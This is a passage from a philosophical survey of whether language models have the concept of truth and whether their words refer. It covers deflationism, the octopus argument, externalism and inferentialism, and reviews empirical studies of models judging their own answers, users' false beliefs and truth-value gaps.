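The third step assumes that a model can accept a sentence as well as output one. A printer could produce thousands of instances of the schema without accepting any of them. A base model might complete an instance correctly and then, in another text, continue the speech of a character who rejects the schema. Horwich describes the concept of truth as a constituent of belief states. If language models have no beliefs, they fail his criterion even if they do well on the tests.

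The best reply is to explain acceptance by what a system does with a sentence. Horwich treats acceptance as one aspect of how people use words, and he thinks we can describe it without mentioning truth. We could say that a system accepts "The bridge is closed" if it relies on that sentence in later reasoning and actions. If a chatbot says that everything in a report is true but then plans a delivery over a bridge the report lists as closed, it probably hasn't accepted the report. If it consistently plans another route and rejects statements that conflict with the closure, it has accepted the report in this sense. This kind of acceptance is close to the thin notion of belief that Chalmers uses.

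Some critics will insist that accepting a sentence also requires consciousness or the ability to answer for what one says. They may be right, but their objection isn't specific to deflationism about truth, because a model that can't accept any sentence would also lack other concepts, such as the concept of a bridge.

### Understanding has to come first

Dummett pointed out a more serious problem. Suppose a woman who knows no Norwegian learns to accept "'Oslo ligger ved kysten' er sant hvis og bare hvis Oslo ligger ved kysten", and every other sentence with the same pattern, by checking that the same words appear twice. She is accepting instances of the T-schema in Norwegian without knowing what "er sant" ("is true") means, or that the sentence is about the coast. A few lines of code could similarly pass the first two tests by adding and deleting the words "It is true that".

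The schema can explain "true" to someone who already understands the sentence that replaces p, or help explain that sentence to someone who already understands "true", but it can't do both at once. We would then have what Horwich calls "a single equation and two unknowns" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

Horwich accepts that a person must grasp propositions before she can have the concept of truth. He therefore can't explain that grasp as knowledge of the conditions under which sentences are true, as Davidson did, so he explains meaning by use. On that view, a model that used "Oslo", "coast" and other ordinary words as people do would understand them, and would need to learn very little more to have the concept of truth.

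But other deflationists explain meaning differently. Field had earlier criticized Tarski for leaving reference unexplained, but by 1994 he had become a deflationist. In his account, a sentence's meaning depends partly on its role in a person's reasoning and partly on what it indicates. Roughly, people tend to accept "It is raining" when it is raining, so their acceptance of the sentence indicates rain. If a model's acceptance of sentences had no such connection with the weather or anything else, the model would have at most part of what understanding requires on Field's account. Other philosophers think deflationists can even accept Davidson's approach to meaning.

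Dummett's objection is therefore especially damaging. Two deflationists could agree completely about truth and look at the same test results, but still disagree about whether a model has the concept of truth, because they disagree about what it takes to understand "Oslo is on the coast".

### A predicate for sentences one understands

Field's version of deflationism uses a sense of "true" that a speaker can apply only to sentences she understands. In this sense, "'Snow is white' is true" has no more content for her than "Snow is white" does. If she knows no Hungarian and calls a Hungarian sentence true because she trusts the person who said it, she needs a translation before she can learn anything about the world from her remark.

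A model could then have a working truth predicate for some subjects and not for others. A model trained only on text might use "17 is prime" much as mathematicians do, but it has never smelled anything. If understanding Frege's sentence about violets requires having smelled something, the model can't call that sentence true in Field's sense. But the same would apply to a person born without a sense of smell, and few people would deny that she can call it true that her friend smells violets. Lacking an experience therefore probably limits understanding less than this argument requires.

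The restriction also means that a system that understands nothing meets the condition automatically, because a system only has to accept the instances it understands. Researchers would first have to show that the model understands a good range of sentences, and the five tests can't establish that on their own.

### Having the concept without the word

Jamin Asay thinks that Horwich ties the concept of truth too closely to language. Asay's *TRUTH: A Concept Unlike Any Other* imagines a community whose language has no word for "true". When its members agree with someone, they repeat what the person said. If one of them has forgotten what a friend said, she has no way to endorse it. But they can still be expert physicists, distinguish describing the world from playing make-believe, and hold that one should believe that there are electrons only if there are electrons. Horwich's criterion implies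 that they lack the concept of truth, because they have no word for the schema to govern, but Asay finds this implausible.

Asay concludes that the concept of truth is part of every propositional thought, which is a thought that can be true or false. Someone can picture white snow without thinking anything true or false. To think *that* snow is white, she also needs the concept of truth, which Asay identifies with the ability to have propositional thoughts at all. Part of the argument starts from Frege's remark:

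1. The thought that snow is white and the thought that it is true that snow is white are the same thought.
2. The second one involves the concept of truth.
3. So the first one does too.

Wyatt objects that if the two thoughts are the same, we could just as reasonably conclude that neither involves the concept of truth, as Ramsey might. Wyatt also derives a contradiction. If the thought that snow is white has the structure "it is true that: snow is white", then the thought that it is true that snow is white has the structure "it is true that: it is true that: snow is white". But these are supposed to be one thought, so it has two different structures, and repeating the step gives it infinitely many.

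These objections seriously weaken Asay's argument, but they don't answer the example of the imaginary community. A deflationist needs a separate reply to it, perhaps that the community's members have many beliefs about electrons and snow but none about truth. They follow a rule about believing in electrons, another about believing in dinosaurs, and so on, and they lack only the means to state all these rules at once. That description seems fair, and it makes the dispute look partly verbal. Asay uses "the concept of truth" for what people need to think that snow is white, while Horwich uses it for what they need to generalize about what people say.

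If Asay is right, the checklist tests for the wrong thing. A language model would have the concept of truth if it had propositional thoughts and lack it otherwise, whether it used the word "true" perfectly or developers had removed the word and all its synonyms from its vocabulary. Asay considers it an empirical question which beings have propositional thoughts. For a language model, the answer depends on whether its internal states represent propositions, and Mácha and Chalmers disagree about that.

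Asay also considers a test from child psychology that doesn't require the word "true". At about age four, children begin to understand that another person can believe something false. Asay agrees that this requires the concept of truth but thinks that younger children already have it, since they don't believe everything they hear. Researchers could give a model similar tasks, but its training text might include many of them.

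### Why competence with "true" doesn't make a model right

Suppose developers train one model on an accurate atlas and another on an atlas in which someone has shuffled the countries, so that Oslo is in France. When asked about Oslo, the second model answers that the city is in France, that this is true, and that anyone who puts it in Norway has said something false. It also accepts "The proposition that Oslo is in France is true if and only if Oslo is in France", which is correct, since both sides are false. The second model could do as well as the first on all five tests, although it puts nearly every city in the wrong country.

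This happens because the instances of the schema, like Tarski's clauses, state no geographical facts. Logicians have proved a precise version of this for arithmetic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, adding only instances of the schema to a theory of arithmetic doesn't let us prove anything new about numbers. Stronger theories of truth, such as Tarski's, do let us prove new things, including that arithmetic is consistent, but they don't tell us where Oslo is either.

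On this view, the concept of truth is easy to have because its role is so limited. Wyatt, in *In defence of the villain*, describes that role as purely expressive. The concept lets a person say that nothing Bruno says about microbiology is true, but it doesn't help her find out whether he is right. To find out, she would need to know some microbiology or ask someone who does.

Deflationists can still say that a model's answers are mostly true, and ask why. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary wants to go to a party, believes that it is at 1001 Northside Avenue, and gets there because her belief is true. A deflationist can explain her success without the word "true" by saying that she believed the party was at 1001 Northside Avenue, and it was. "Her belief was true" is a convenient way to say this when we don't know which address she had in mind.

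Likewise, the first model is right about Oslo because its answer is that Oslo is in Norway, and Oslo is in Norway. A deflationist would explain why it gets hundreds of other cities right by describing how surveyors made the atlas and how training on the atlas changed the model's weights.

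## The claim that truth depends on words referring to the world

A deflationist who explains why a model is right about Oslo assumes that its answer is about Oslo. A correspondence theorist has to explain why it is, because a sentence can match or fail to match the world only if its words are connected to things. Even a simple sentence needs a name that refers to something and a predicate that applies to some things and not to others. Tarski's clauses list these connections but, as Field objected, don't explain them.

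Suppose a chatbot outputs "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". If a student had written this about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, it would be false, because Kurt Gödel proved it. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a model's sentence is like the student's or like a trail in the sand that ants happen to leave in the shape of the same words. The ants have not made a mistake about Peano, because their trail is not about him. The model's only connection to Peano is through text, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for its words to refer to him.

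### The octopus on the cable

The best-known argument that it is not enough comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish form, the observable side of language such as marks on a page, from meaning, which relates forms to what speakers use them to communicate. They illustrate the difference with a story:

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable.
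2. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies.
3. The octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to sound right.
4. A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often used in similar exchanges.
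5. A bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no useful reply.

The octopus fools A for a while because A supplies the meaning of its replies. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, since its training data do not show what the forms are about. They think more text would not help.

This has held up poorly as a prediction about performance. In 2019 Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, an early language model, and the model produced "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to communicate. But a system that learns general patterns, such as how to add, does not need to memorize every case.

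A model might still give good advice about bears without its word "bear" referring to anything. The argument that it doesn't refer depends on the premise that the training data contain only form, and Bender and Koller allow exceptions. In another of their examples, a model trained on all the Java programs on the website GitHub has to predict a program's output. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. Bender and Koller granted that a system equipped to recognize these tests would have partial grounding. Developers now run models' code and reward correct results, so the argument applies most clearly to base models.

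Mandelkern and Linzen also note that the octopus argument is about whether a system can *learn* how words are connected to things, while they ask whether its words *have* such a connection. The octopus could not pick a coconut out of a pile of objects. A model trained only on text could not pick Peano out of a group photograph, but neither could most people who have read about him. When those people use the name "Peano", it still refers to him.

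### Meaning and intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for a stronger conclusion:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models cannot have these intentions and beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

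To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat and assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said is false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though her listeners reasonably understood it differently.

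They think the same holds for all language, since people could have used any string of letters to mean anything. Conventions give words their usual meanings, but a speaker still has to be following a particular set of conventions. For example, "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in Britain but is about footwear in Canada.

The intentions do not have to be conscious. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain an implicit belief as a set of internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with their properties. An implicit intention is a connection from such units to behaviour. They give several reasons why language models lack both:

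- Tokens are often fragments of words, so they do not match the units of meaning.
- The token for "bat" gets the same vector in a text about animals as in one about cricket.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it registers that its vectors stand for words.
- Training only ever teaches the model to predict tokens.

These reasons are weaker than the case for the first premise. The vector for "bat" is the same in every context only when it enters the network. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) explains that later layers take account of context, so "play" in "the children play" gets a different representation from "play" in "theatrical play". The point about predicting tokens commits the redescription fallacy. *Denotation Without Answerability*, by the blogger anotherpanacea, adds that describing people's neurons in a similar way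 would leave out their intentions too.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition also makes their second premise testable. By that definition, the Othello network's internal states nearly count as implicit beliefs about the board. If a language model has similar states for people and places, it meets at least part of their standard.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain how people can learn things from chatbots. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly". The user assumes that "bat" stands for the animal because only that reading answers her question. She treats the words as if a competent English speaker had produced them, which gives them what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning".

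On this view, the chatbot's sentence about Peano is not false, and "Paris is in France" is not true when it comes from a chatbot. A student who reads the sentence about Peano as English and believes it still ends up with a false belief. The view therefore makes little difference to how people test chatbots, because anyone who marks a chatbot's answers already reads them as English.

### Names passed from speaker to speaker

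Externalists about reference think that a speaker can refer to something without knowing much about it. Mandelkern and Linzen give the example of Luke, a student whose only information about Peano is a sentence he has read, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke texts a friend that Peano proved this. His text is false, because Gödel proved it. The word "Peano" in his text must therefore refer to Peano, since the text would be true if the word referred to whoever fits Luke's belief.

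Kripke explained such cases by a causal chain like the one that links "Cicero" to Cicero. A name keeps its reference as it passes from speaker to speaker, even if some of them have false beliefs about the person. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words for kinds of things. Many people cannot tell elms from beeches, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she is wrong, because her word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

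Putnam also imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid people call "water" looks and behaves like ours but has a different chemical composition. Even before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, the word referred to different liquids in the two places, because people on each planet had learned it in contact with their own liquid.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. The people who wrote "Peano" in a model's training text belonged to a chain of speakers that leads back to Peano, so the text is more than a set of shapes. If a model learns from the sentence that Luke read and then outputs it, the model's word may refer to Peano for the same reason Luke's does. The ants' trail has no such history. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, also uses Kripke's theory to argue that names in models' outputs refer. On this view, the model's sentence is about Peano, and it is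 false.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that a language model's words refer, because that depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers. They describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has contact with the world only through text on a screen. If he learned to send sensible messages, most people would presumably accept that his word "Peano" referred to Peano. This suggests that a speaker can refer to things without ever having perceived the outside world. But Izzy has a human mind, so the case does not show that a language model meets the other requirements for reference.

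Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism but think that reference still requires intention. Kripke wrote that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model cannot intend, even implicitly, to follow other speakers, so it cannot inherit the reference of their words.

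Mandelkern and Linzen allow that reference may require a minimal intention of this kind, such as a small child might have, and they leave open whether models have it. The aardvark example shows that a new intention can break the chain. Kripke's own condition implies that the chain also breaks when a system has no intention either way, but the example doesn't show this.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also criticize the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who think a system can refer without any intention. On Cappelen and Dever's theory, a name in a system's output can refer to the main source of the information the system associates with that name. But millions of people are named Muhammad. If most of the information came from a famous boxer, a chatbot that told a customer named Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

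This is a good objection to a theory that considers only training data. But the customer's name would usually reach the model through the conversation, which connects the output to him. When Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the word "tall", they set aside cases in which an output takes its meaning from a user's prompt. Nearly everything a chatbot writes is a reply to a prompt, so this exception could cover much of its output.

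In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp offers a compromise in which words can get meaning both from the beliefs and intentions of the person who produces them and from the language they belong to. Human speech gets meaning in both ways, while a model's output gets it only from the language. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It denies that models belong to human chains of communication but holds that their outputs can still be true or false.

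Pepp's compromise seems the most plausible of these positions. It allows the sentence about Peano to be false without assuming that the model intended anything. It also accounts for what is right in the bat example, because an output may have no definite meaning when neither the language nor the conversation makes it clear.

### Borrowed grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) agree that models benefit from the links between human words and the world, but deny that models have such links themselves. People who write about Paris have seen the city, or have learned about it from others who have, and they can be asked to justify what they write. A model can exploit the patterns this leaves in their texts. Floridi and colleagues conclude that models circumvent the problem of grounding by using content that people have already grounded.

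They explain this in terms of disquotation, the step from mentioning a sentence to using it. In their view, a model never takes this step. It rearranges quoted words into new quoted words, a process they call "re-quotation". The reader then interprets the result as a claim about the world.

Their mathematical framework compares two sets of propositions. For a person in situation h, who wants to know something, P_human(h) contains what a well-informed person could conclude from reliable texts. P_AI(h) contains what a reader takes the model's output to state. The output is sound if

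P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Suppose the person asks what photosynthesis needs, and reliable texts list light, carbon dioxide and water. "Light and carbon dioxide" is then sound but incomplete, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is a hallucination. The sentence about Peano is also a hallucination, because reliable texts credit Gödel. But a sound output can be false. If the reliable texts contained a mistake, a model that repeated it would still be sound by this definition.

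The framework cannot show that models fail to refer, because Floridi and colleagues assume this when they set it up. They leave the interpretation of the output to the reader and give the model no direct relation to the world. An externalist could accept most of their description and still conclude that the model refers to Peano. Nobody alive today knew Peano, so everyone who uses his name relies on links that other people made, which Kripke considers the ordinary way to refer to the dead.

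Floridi and colleagues could reply that living people have at least met other people and know what it is to be a person. That difference is real, but it affects how well someone understands the sentence more than whom the sentence is about. Floridi and colleagues also blame hallucinations on the lack of grounding, but Luke has normal human experience and was still wrong about Peano.

### Meaning as a role in reasoning

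Inferentialists think a sentence gets its meaning from its role in reasoning, including what follows from it and what it rules out, so they do not start from a link between "Peano" and the man. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) applies Brandom's version of this view to language models. Brandom holds speakers responsible for their assertions and gives a central place to inferences that depend on what words mean, not just on logical form. For example, people infer "This is a fruit" from "This is an apple" without adding the premise that all apples are fruit. Arai and Tsugawa argue that models learn such inferences directly from patterns in text.

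On this account, the sentence about Peano means what it does partly because it implies that somebody has proved that arithmetic is incomplete and conflicts with the claim that nobody has. The word "true" works rather like a pronoun. Someone who calls the sentence true refers back to it and endorses it.

Arai and Tsugawa combine this with a consensus theory of truth, which holds that a language community's norms determine what is true. For chatbots, they locate these norms partly in the human feedback used in training, where a low rating acts as a sanction. They prefer this theory to a correspondence theory because they think a text-only model has no independent access to the facts. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", the model would probably learn the false version. Its access to the truth therefore depends on people, who can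 easily distort it.

The apple example may count against the consensus theory, however. Intuitively, the model would be wrong because of what apples look like. A consensus theorist could answer that it would be wrong because it disagrees with the wider community. But suppose all records of Gödel's proof disappeared and everyone came to believe that Peano had proved the theorem. A correspondence theorist would still count that claim as false, whereas a simple consensus theory would make it true. Someone could avoid this result by keeping the inferentialist account of meaning but dropping the consensus theory of truth, as many deflationists would.

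Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that following patterns of inference is enough for meaning. The rules for "and" let a reasoner infer "A and B" from A and B separately, and infer either one from "A and B". An electrical gate that switches on only when both inputs are on has the same structure, but it does not mean anything. They conclude that the rules give "and" a meaning only if A and B already express propositions. An inferentialist can reply that a language model connects a vast number of words, but must then explain why complexity makes a difference.

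Floridi and colleagues also draw on Brandom but reach the opposite conclusion from Arai and Tsugawa. They think only conscious agents who can give reasons and take responsibility can take part in the practices that create meaning. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that it is unclear whether models count as rational agents in Brandom's sense. They also see a tension between Brandom's theory, which works with separate propositions, and models, which compute with continuous vectors.

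### Truth conditions, understanding and finding out

These arguments bear on three possible results, which are easy to confuse:

- **Truth conditions:** the model's sentence is true if Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and false if he did not.
- **Understanding:** the model grasps what it would be for Peano to have proved this.
- **Finding out:** the model can discover whether he did.

A sentence can have truth conditions even if the machine that produced it understands nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is normally meaningful, because the copier preserves what the writer meant. A person can also understand a sentence without being able to find out whether it is true. A historian understands "Peano sneezed on his tenth birthday" but probably has no way to check it.

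If the externalist argument succeeds, it shows only that the model's sentence has truth conditions. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some models' internal states refer to things in the world, especially after training on human feedback. But they explicitly do not claim that these models understand language or have any conception of truth.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding makes mistakes possible, since a model can be wrong about Peano only if its output is about him. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that the externalist account may make reference look too thin, as if it were only a historical link from a token to an object. But Luke's reference to Peano is almost as thin, and few people would deny that his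 text is false.

The octopus argument is mainly about understanding, so it can be right even if externalists are right about reference. Reference also does not settle whether a model can find out the facts. A system can refer to things and still be unable to detect a new error, as *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) argues. To call a statement true in the correspondence theorist's sense, a model would need to produce an output with truth conditions and, arguably, understand those conditions. It would not need to be able to check whether they are met, because people call many statements true that they cannot check.

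### Images, sensors and tools

Many current chatbots can process images, search the web and run code, so they have sources of information that the octopus lacked. Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems trained on form alone, and they accept that adding photographs to text could help a system learn meaning. In one of their thought experiments, a model is trained on text and on photographs that are not linked to each other, and is then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Developers now train models on images paired with captions, so the argument does not cover those models.

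Images make less difference to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument. Images could give a model information about bats that text does not, but the model might still lack intentions. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Images may matter more to inferentialists. Arai and Tsugawa note that Brandom's own version of inferentialism leaves room for perception, so it may be a better fit for models that process images than for text-only models.

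Floridi and colleagues think none of these additions solves the problem. In their view, a photograph is another human-made representation, a robot only processes sensor data, and search results are more content for the model to rearrange. Their argument is convincing for search results but less so for a live camera, because what the camera records depends on what is in front of it, not on what anyone has written. If processing representations prevented contact with the world, processing signals from the eyes would prevent it for people too. Floridi and colleagues would answer that people also experience what they see, so the dispute becomes partly about whether machines can have experiences.

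A camera would not help with Peano, who died long ago. A search tool would let the model look up the proof, find Gödel's name and correct its answer. An externalist could then accept that the model had discovered its earlier sentence was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that the model had replaced one meaningless string with another, though the new one would be more useful to the reader.

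## How models use "true" and "false" in practice

It is fairly easy to test how a chatbot uses the words "true" and "false", although no experiment can settle whether "Peano" in its output refers to Peano. The T-schema implies that a model that states something should also call it true when asked. Researchers have tested this, as well as how models handle false beliefs, half-right statements and statements about one another's truth. The models make many mistakes. These could show that models lack the concept of truth, but most of the mistakes have a simpler explanation.

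### Judging their own answers

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) uses this example to introduce generator-validator consistency, which measures how often a model's verdict on an answer is consistent with how it generated that answer.

Asking a model whether its own answers are correct is a poor test of consistency, because a model that always said "True" would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues therefore asked models for a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. For "What is 89541 - 9374?", a model might give 80167 as the correct answer and 98815 as the incorrect one. It was consistent if it later called the first true and the second false. For factual questions, it was consistent if it picked the answer it had given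 as correct.

GPT-4 was consistent on 95 per cent of the factual questions, 76 per cent of the sums and 62 per cent of the puzzles about changing one number in an equation. Guessing would give about 50 per cent. GPT-4 probably did worse on the sums than on the facts because it was bad at judging a five-digit subtraction in one word, without any working. If it had not understood "true" or "correct", it would probably have done badly on the facts too.

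Li and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, on its own consistent answers. Its consistency rose from 60 to 93 per cent. It also became more accurate at both answering and judging answers, although the training data didn't mark which answers were right. A model can be consistent and still be wrong, but it is less likely to make the same mistake both when answering and when judging.

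Later models still reject some answers they are likely to give and accept others they would hardly ever give. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that part of this mismatch is harmless. If a user asks for an example of a noble gas, a model will output "helium" far more often than "oganesson", but it should accept both as correct.

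Rodriguez and colleagues correct for this by also asking the model for a wrong answer. They start from an ideal speaker who never gives an answer she believes to be of the wrong kind. For any answer y:

- P(y, when someone asks for a correct answer) = P(y is correct) × P(she chooses y, if it is correct)
- P(y, when someone asks for an incorrect answer) = P(y is incorrect) × P(she chooses y, if it is incorrect)

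Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds that y is correct, if the two probabilities of choosing y are about equal. Suppose a model outputs "helium" 40 per cent of the time when the user wants a noble gas and 0.1 per cent of the time when the user wants something else. For "oganesson" the figures are 0.2 and 0.0005 per cent. Both ratios are 400 to 1, so the model gives both answers the same odds of being correct.

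Under the T-schema, a speaker who accepts a statement should also accept that it is true, however rarely they make the statement. A low probability of outputting "oganesson" is therefore no evidence that a model misuses "true".

Newer models also recognize facts that they cannot state. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested GPT 5.4 on the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. The model gave the right score for 50 per cent of the games. When given proposed scores, it accepted 80 per cent of the right ones and rejected 88 per cent of the wrong ones.

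Suppose Alice and Bob remember different scores for the same game, and Alice is right. If the model judges the two scores independently, it accepts only Alice's in about 70 per cent of such cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only Bob's in 2.4 per cent (0.20 × 0.12). It rejects both in about 18 per cent and accepts both in about 10 per cent, although a game has only one final score.

People also recognize names more easily than they recall them, so the gap between stating and recognizing is not a sign of confusion about truth. It is more worrying that the model sometimes accepts two incompatible answers. To find out how this happens, Davidson and colleagues trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". The models consistently learned to recognize these facts before they could state them. When the researchers replaced the answers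 in the training text with new ones, the models began to state the new answers but still accepted the old ones too.

This is more reasonable than it sounds, because the new text never said that the old answers were wrong, and a disease can have two cures. But GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a similar mistake about the American singles chart, where only one song holds a given rank each week. They were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that rank a week earlier or later. More reasoning did not noticeably improve their verdicts on such facts, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements. The verdicts seem to depend partly on how familiar a combination of words is, as people who think that models judge plausibility would expect.

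### What a user believes and what is true

People can believe things that are not true, and anyone who has the concept of truth should be able to distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Suppose a user writes, "I believe that we only use 10% of our brains. Do I believe that we only use 10% of our brains?" The right answer is yes, because the question is about what the user believes, not about brains.

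Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, put questions of this form to 15 models. When a user's belief was false, the models correctly confirmed that the user held it only 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent when the false belief was a third person's. The team later tested 24 models for a 2025 paper, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*. GPT-4o confirmed 98.2 per cent of users' true beliefs but only 64.4 per cent of their false ones. DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers, confirmed over 90 per cent of true beliefs but only 14.4 per cent of false ones.

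The most recent models were over 90 per cent reliable at telling which claims were true, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify...*, so they did not fail for lack of that ability. The ability itself may have led them to fail. A model that answers "No" to the question about brains may be answering a different question, whether people really use only 10 per cent of their brains.

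Nguyen and Salim (2026) found good evidence for this explanation in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They tested ten open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families on 1,000 statements from the earlier test, half of them false. They also replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. With "vaguely remember", the difference was 50 points. With "seriously doubt", the models were 14 points less accurate when the claim was true. This fits the explanation, since a model that checks the claim itself will agree with a user who doubts something false.

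In 43 per cent of the written reasoning that Nguyen and Salim sampled, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these passages led to the right answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the others. The researchers then added an instruction about checking facts. The table shows accuracy on false claims for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", averaged over the ten models:

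| Instruction | Accuracy on false claims |
|---|---|
| The model must check the facts | 37.2% |
| No instruction | 48.3% |
| The model may check the facts | 56.8% |
| The model must not check the facts | 80.7% |

A one-sentence instruction removed most of the errors, so the models could evidently do the task. Nguyen and Salim did not test any leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

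These mistakes are hard to explain if models are indifferent to truth. The user has just said what she believes, so a system that only continued the text in a likely way should readily answer "Yes". The models went wrong by bringing in facts that were irrelevant to the question. Post-training may have taught them to correct users' errors, which is usually helpful.

Models do better when the text itself says what is true. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested models on stories such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Models with about 7 billion weights or more could answer "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup itself. One part of the model's internal state held the colour, and another determined whether the answer would be about Anna's belief or about reality. When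 the researchers overwrote the second part, the model switched answers.

Even fairly small models can represent a belief separately from the facts, though this ability may be less robust than it is in people. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes that in earlier studies models did worse than people on stories about false beliefs, and that minor changes to the stories often led the models to make mistakes.

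### Statements that are neither true nor false

Suppose five patients took a drug and three improved. "The patients improved" does not seem true, because two did not. But "The patients didn't improve" does not seem true either. Many linguists think that in such cases neither sentence is true or false, which they call a truth-value gap. Adding "all" removes the gap, so "All the patients improved" is false and "Not all the patients improved" is true.

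Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, gave 100 scenarios of this kind to seven open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which could answer "True", "False" or "Neither". The models were nearly perfect on sentences with "all" and on groups whose members were all alike. But on average they answered "Neither" to both of the sentences without "all" in only 5 per cent of the scenarios, and no model did so in more than 15 per cent. For four of the seven, the most common response was to call both sentences false. The models answered "Neither" more often to the positive sentence (40 per cent of the time) than to the negative one, which they called false 84 per cent of the time.

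Explaining the rule did not reliably help. With the explanation, the model Yi-1.5 recognized the gap in 56 per cent of the scenarios, up from 1 per cent. But Llama 3.1 called both sentences false in 99 per cent, up from 54 per cent. The researchers suggest that some models applied only the part of the rule that said neither sentence was *true*. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average rate of recognizing the gap from 5 to 1 per cent. When they called a positive sentence false, they had nearly always first replaced a phrase like "the dogs" with "all the dogs" in their reasoning.

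Nakshbandi and colleagues conclude that the models confuse "not true" with "false". The models' answers can be defended, though. Wright derived from the T-schema that "p" is not true if and only if "not p" is true. If "The patients didn't improve" is the exact negation of "The patients improved", one of the two must therefore be true. Someone who wants to keep both the T-schema and ordinary logic can reply that the sentences are not exact negations, because "The patients improved" means that all of them did and "The patients didn't improve" means that none did. If only some improved, both sentences are false, which is what four of the models most often answered. The prompt also told the models to act as a "strict logician", which may have encouraged this reading.

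Most people also reject both sentences when they have only two options, as 23 of 25 adults did in an earlier experiment. The models would have done fairly well on that test too, since they rejected both sentences in 61 to 97 per cent of the scenarios, depending on the model. Adults differ from the models when they have a third option, often describing both sentences as neither completely true nor completely false.

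In other respects the models resembled people. They accepted "The patients improved" in 25 per cent of the scenarios with only one exception, but in less than 10 per cent of the others, and human speakers also overlook the occasional exception. Yi-1.5 accepted the positive sentence in 39 per cent of all the scenarios. Some preschool children also accept such sentences, and they seem to understand "the patients" as "some patients". The experiment suggests that small models treat "true" and "false" as the only two options more rigidly than most adults do. Some philosophers do the same on principle, so this is weak evidence that the models lack the concept of truth.

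### Working out truth step by step

Facts about patients determine whether a sentence about patients is true. It is less clear what determines the truth of sentences about truth, such as the liar sentence. Tarski kept such sentences out of a language by reserving the word "true" for a richer one. In 1975 Kripke showed how a language can contain its own truth predicate if some of its sentences never get a truth value. His method can be described in three steps:

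1. Mark every statement as "unknown".
2. In each round, work out as many values as possible from those in the previous round. An "and" statement is false if either part is false, true if both parts are true, and otherwise unknown. "Not" swaps true and false, and leaves unknown as it is.
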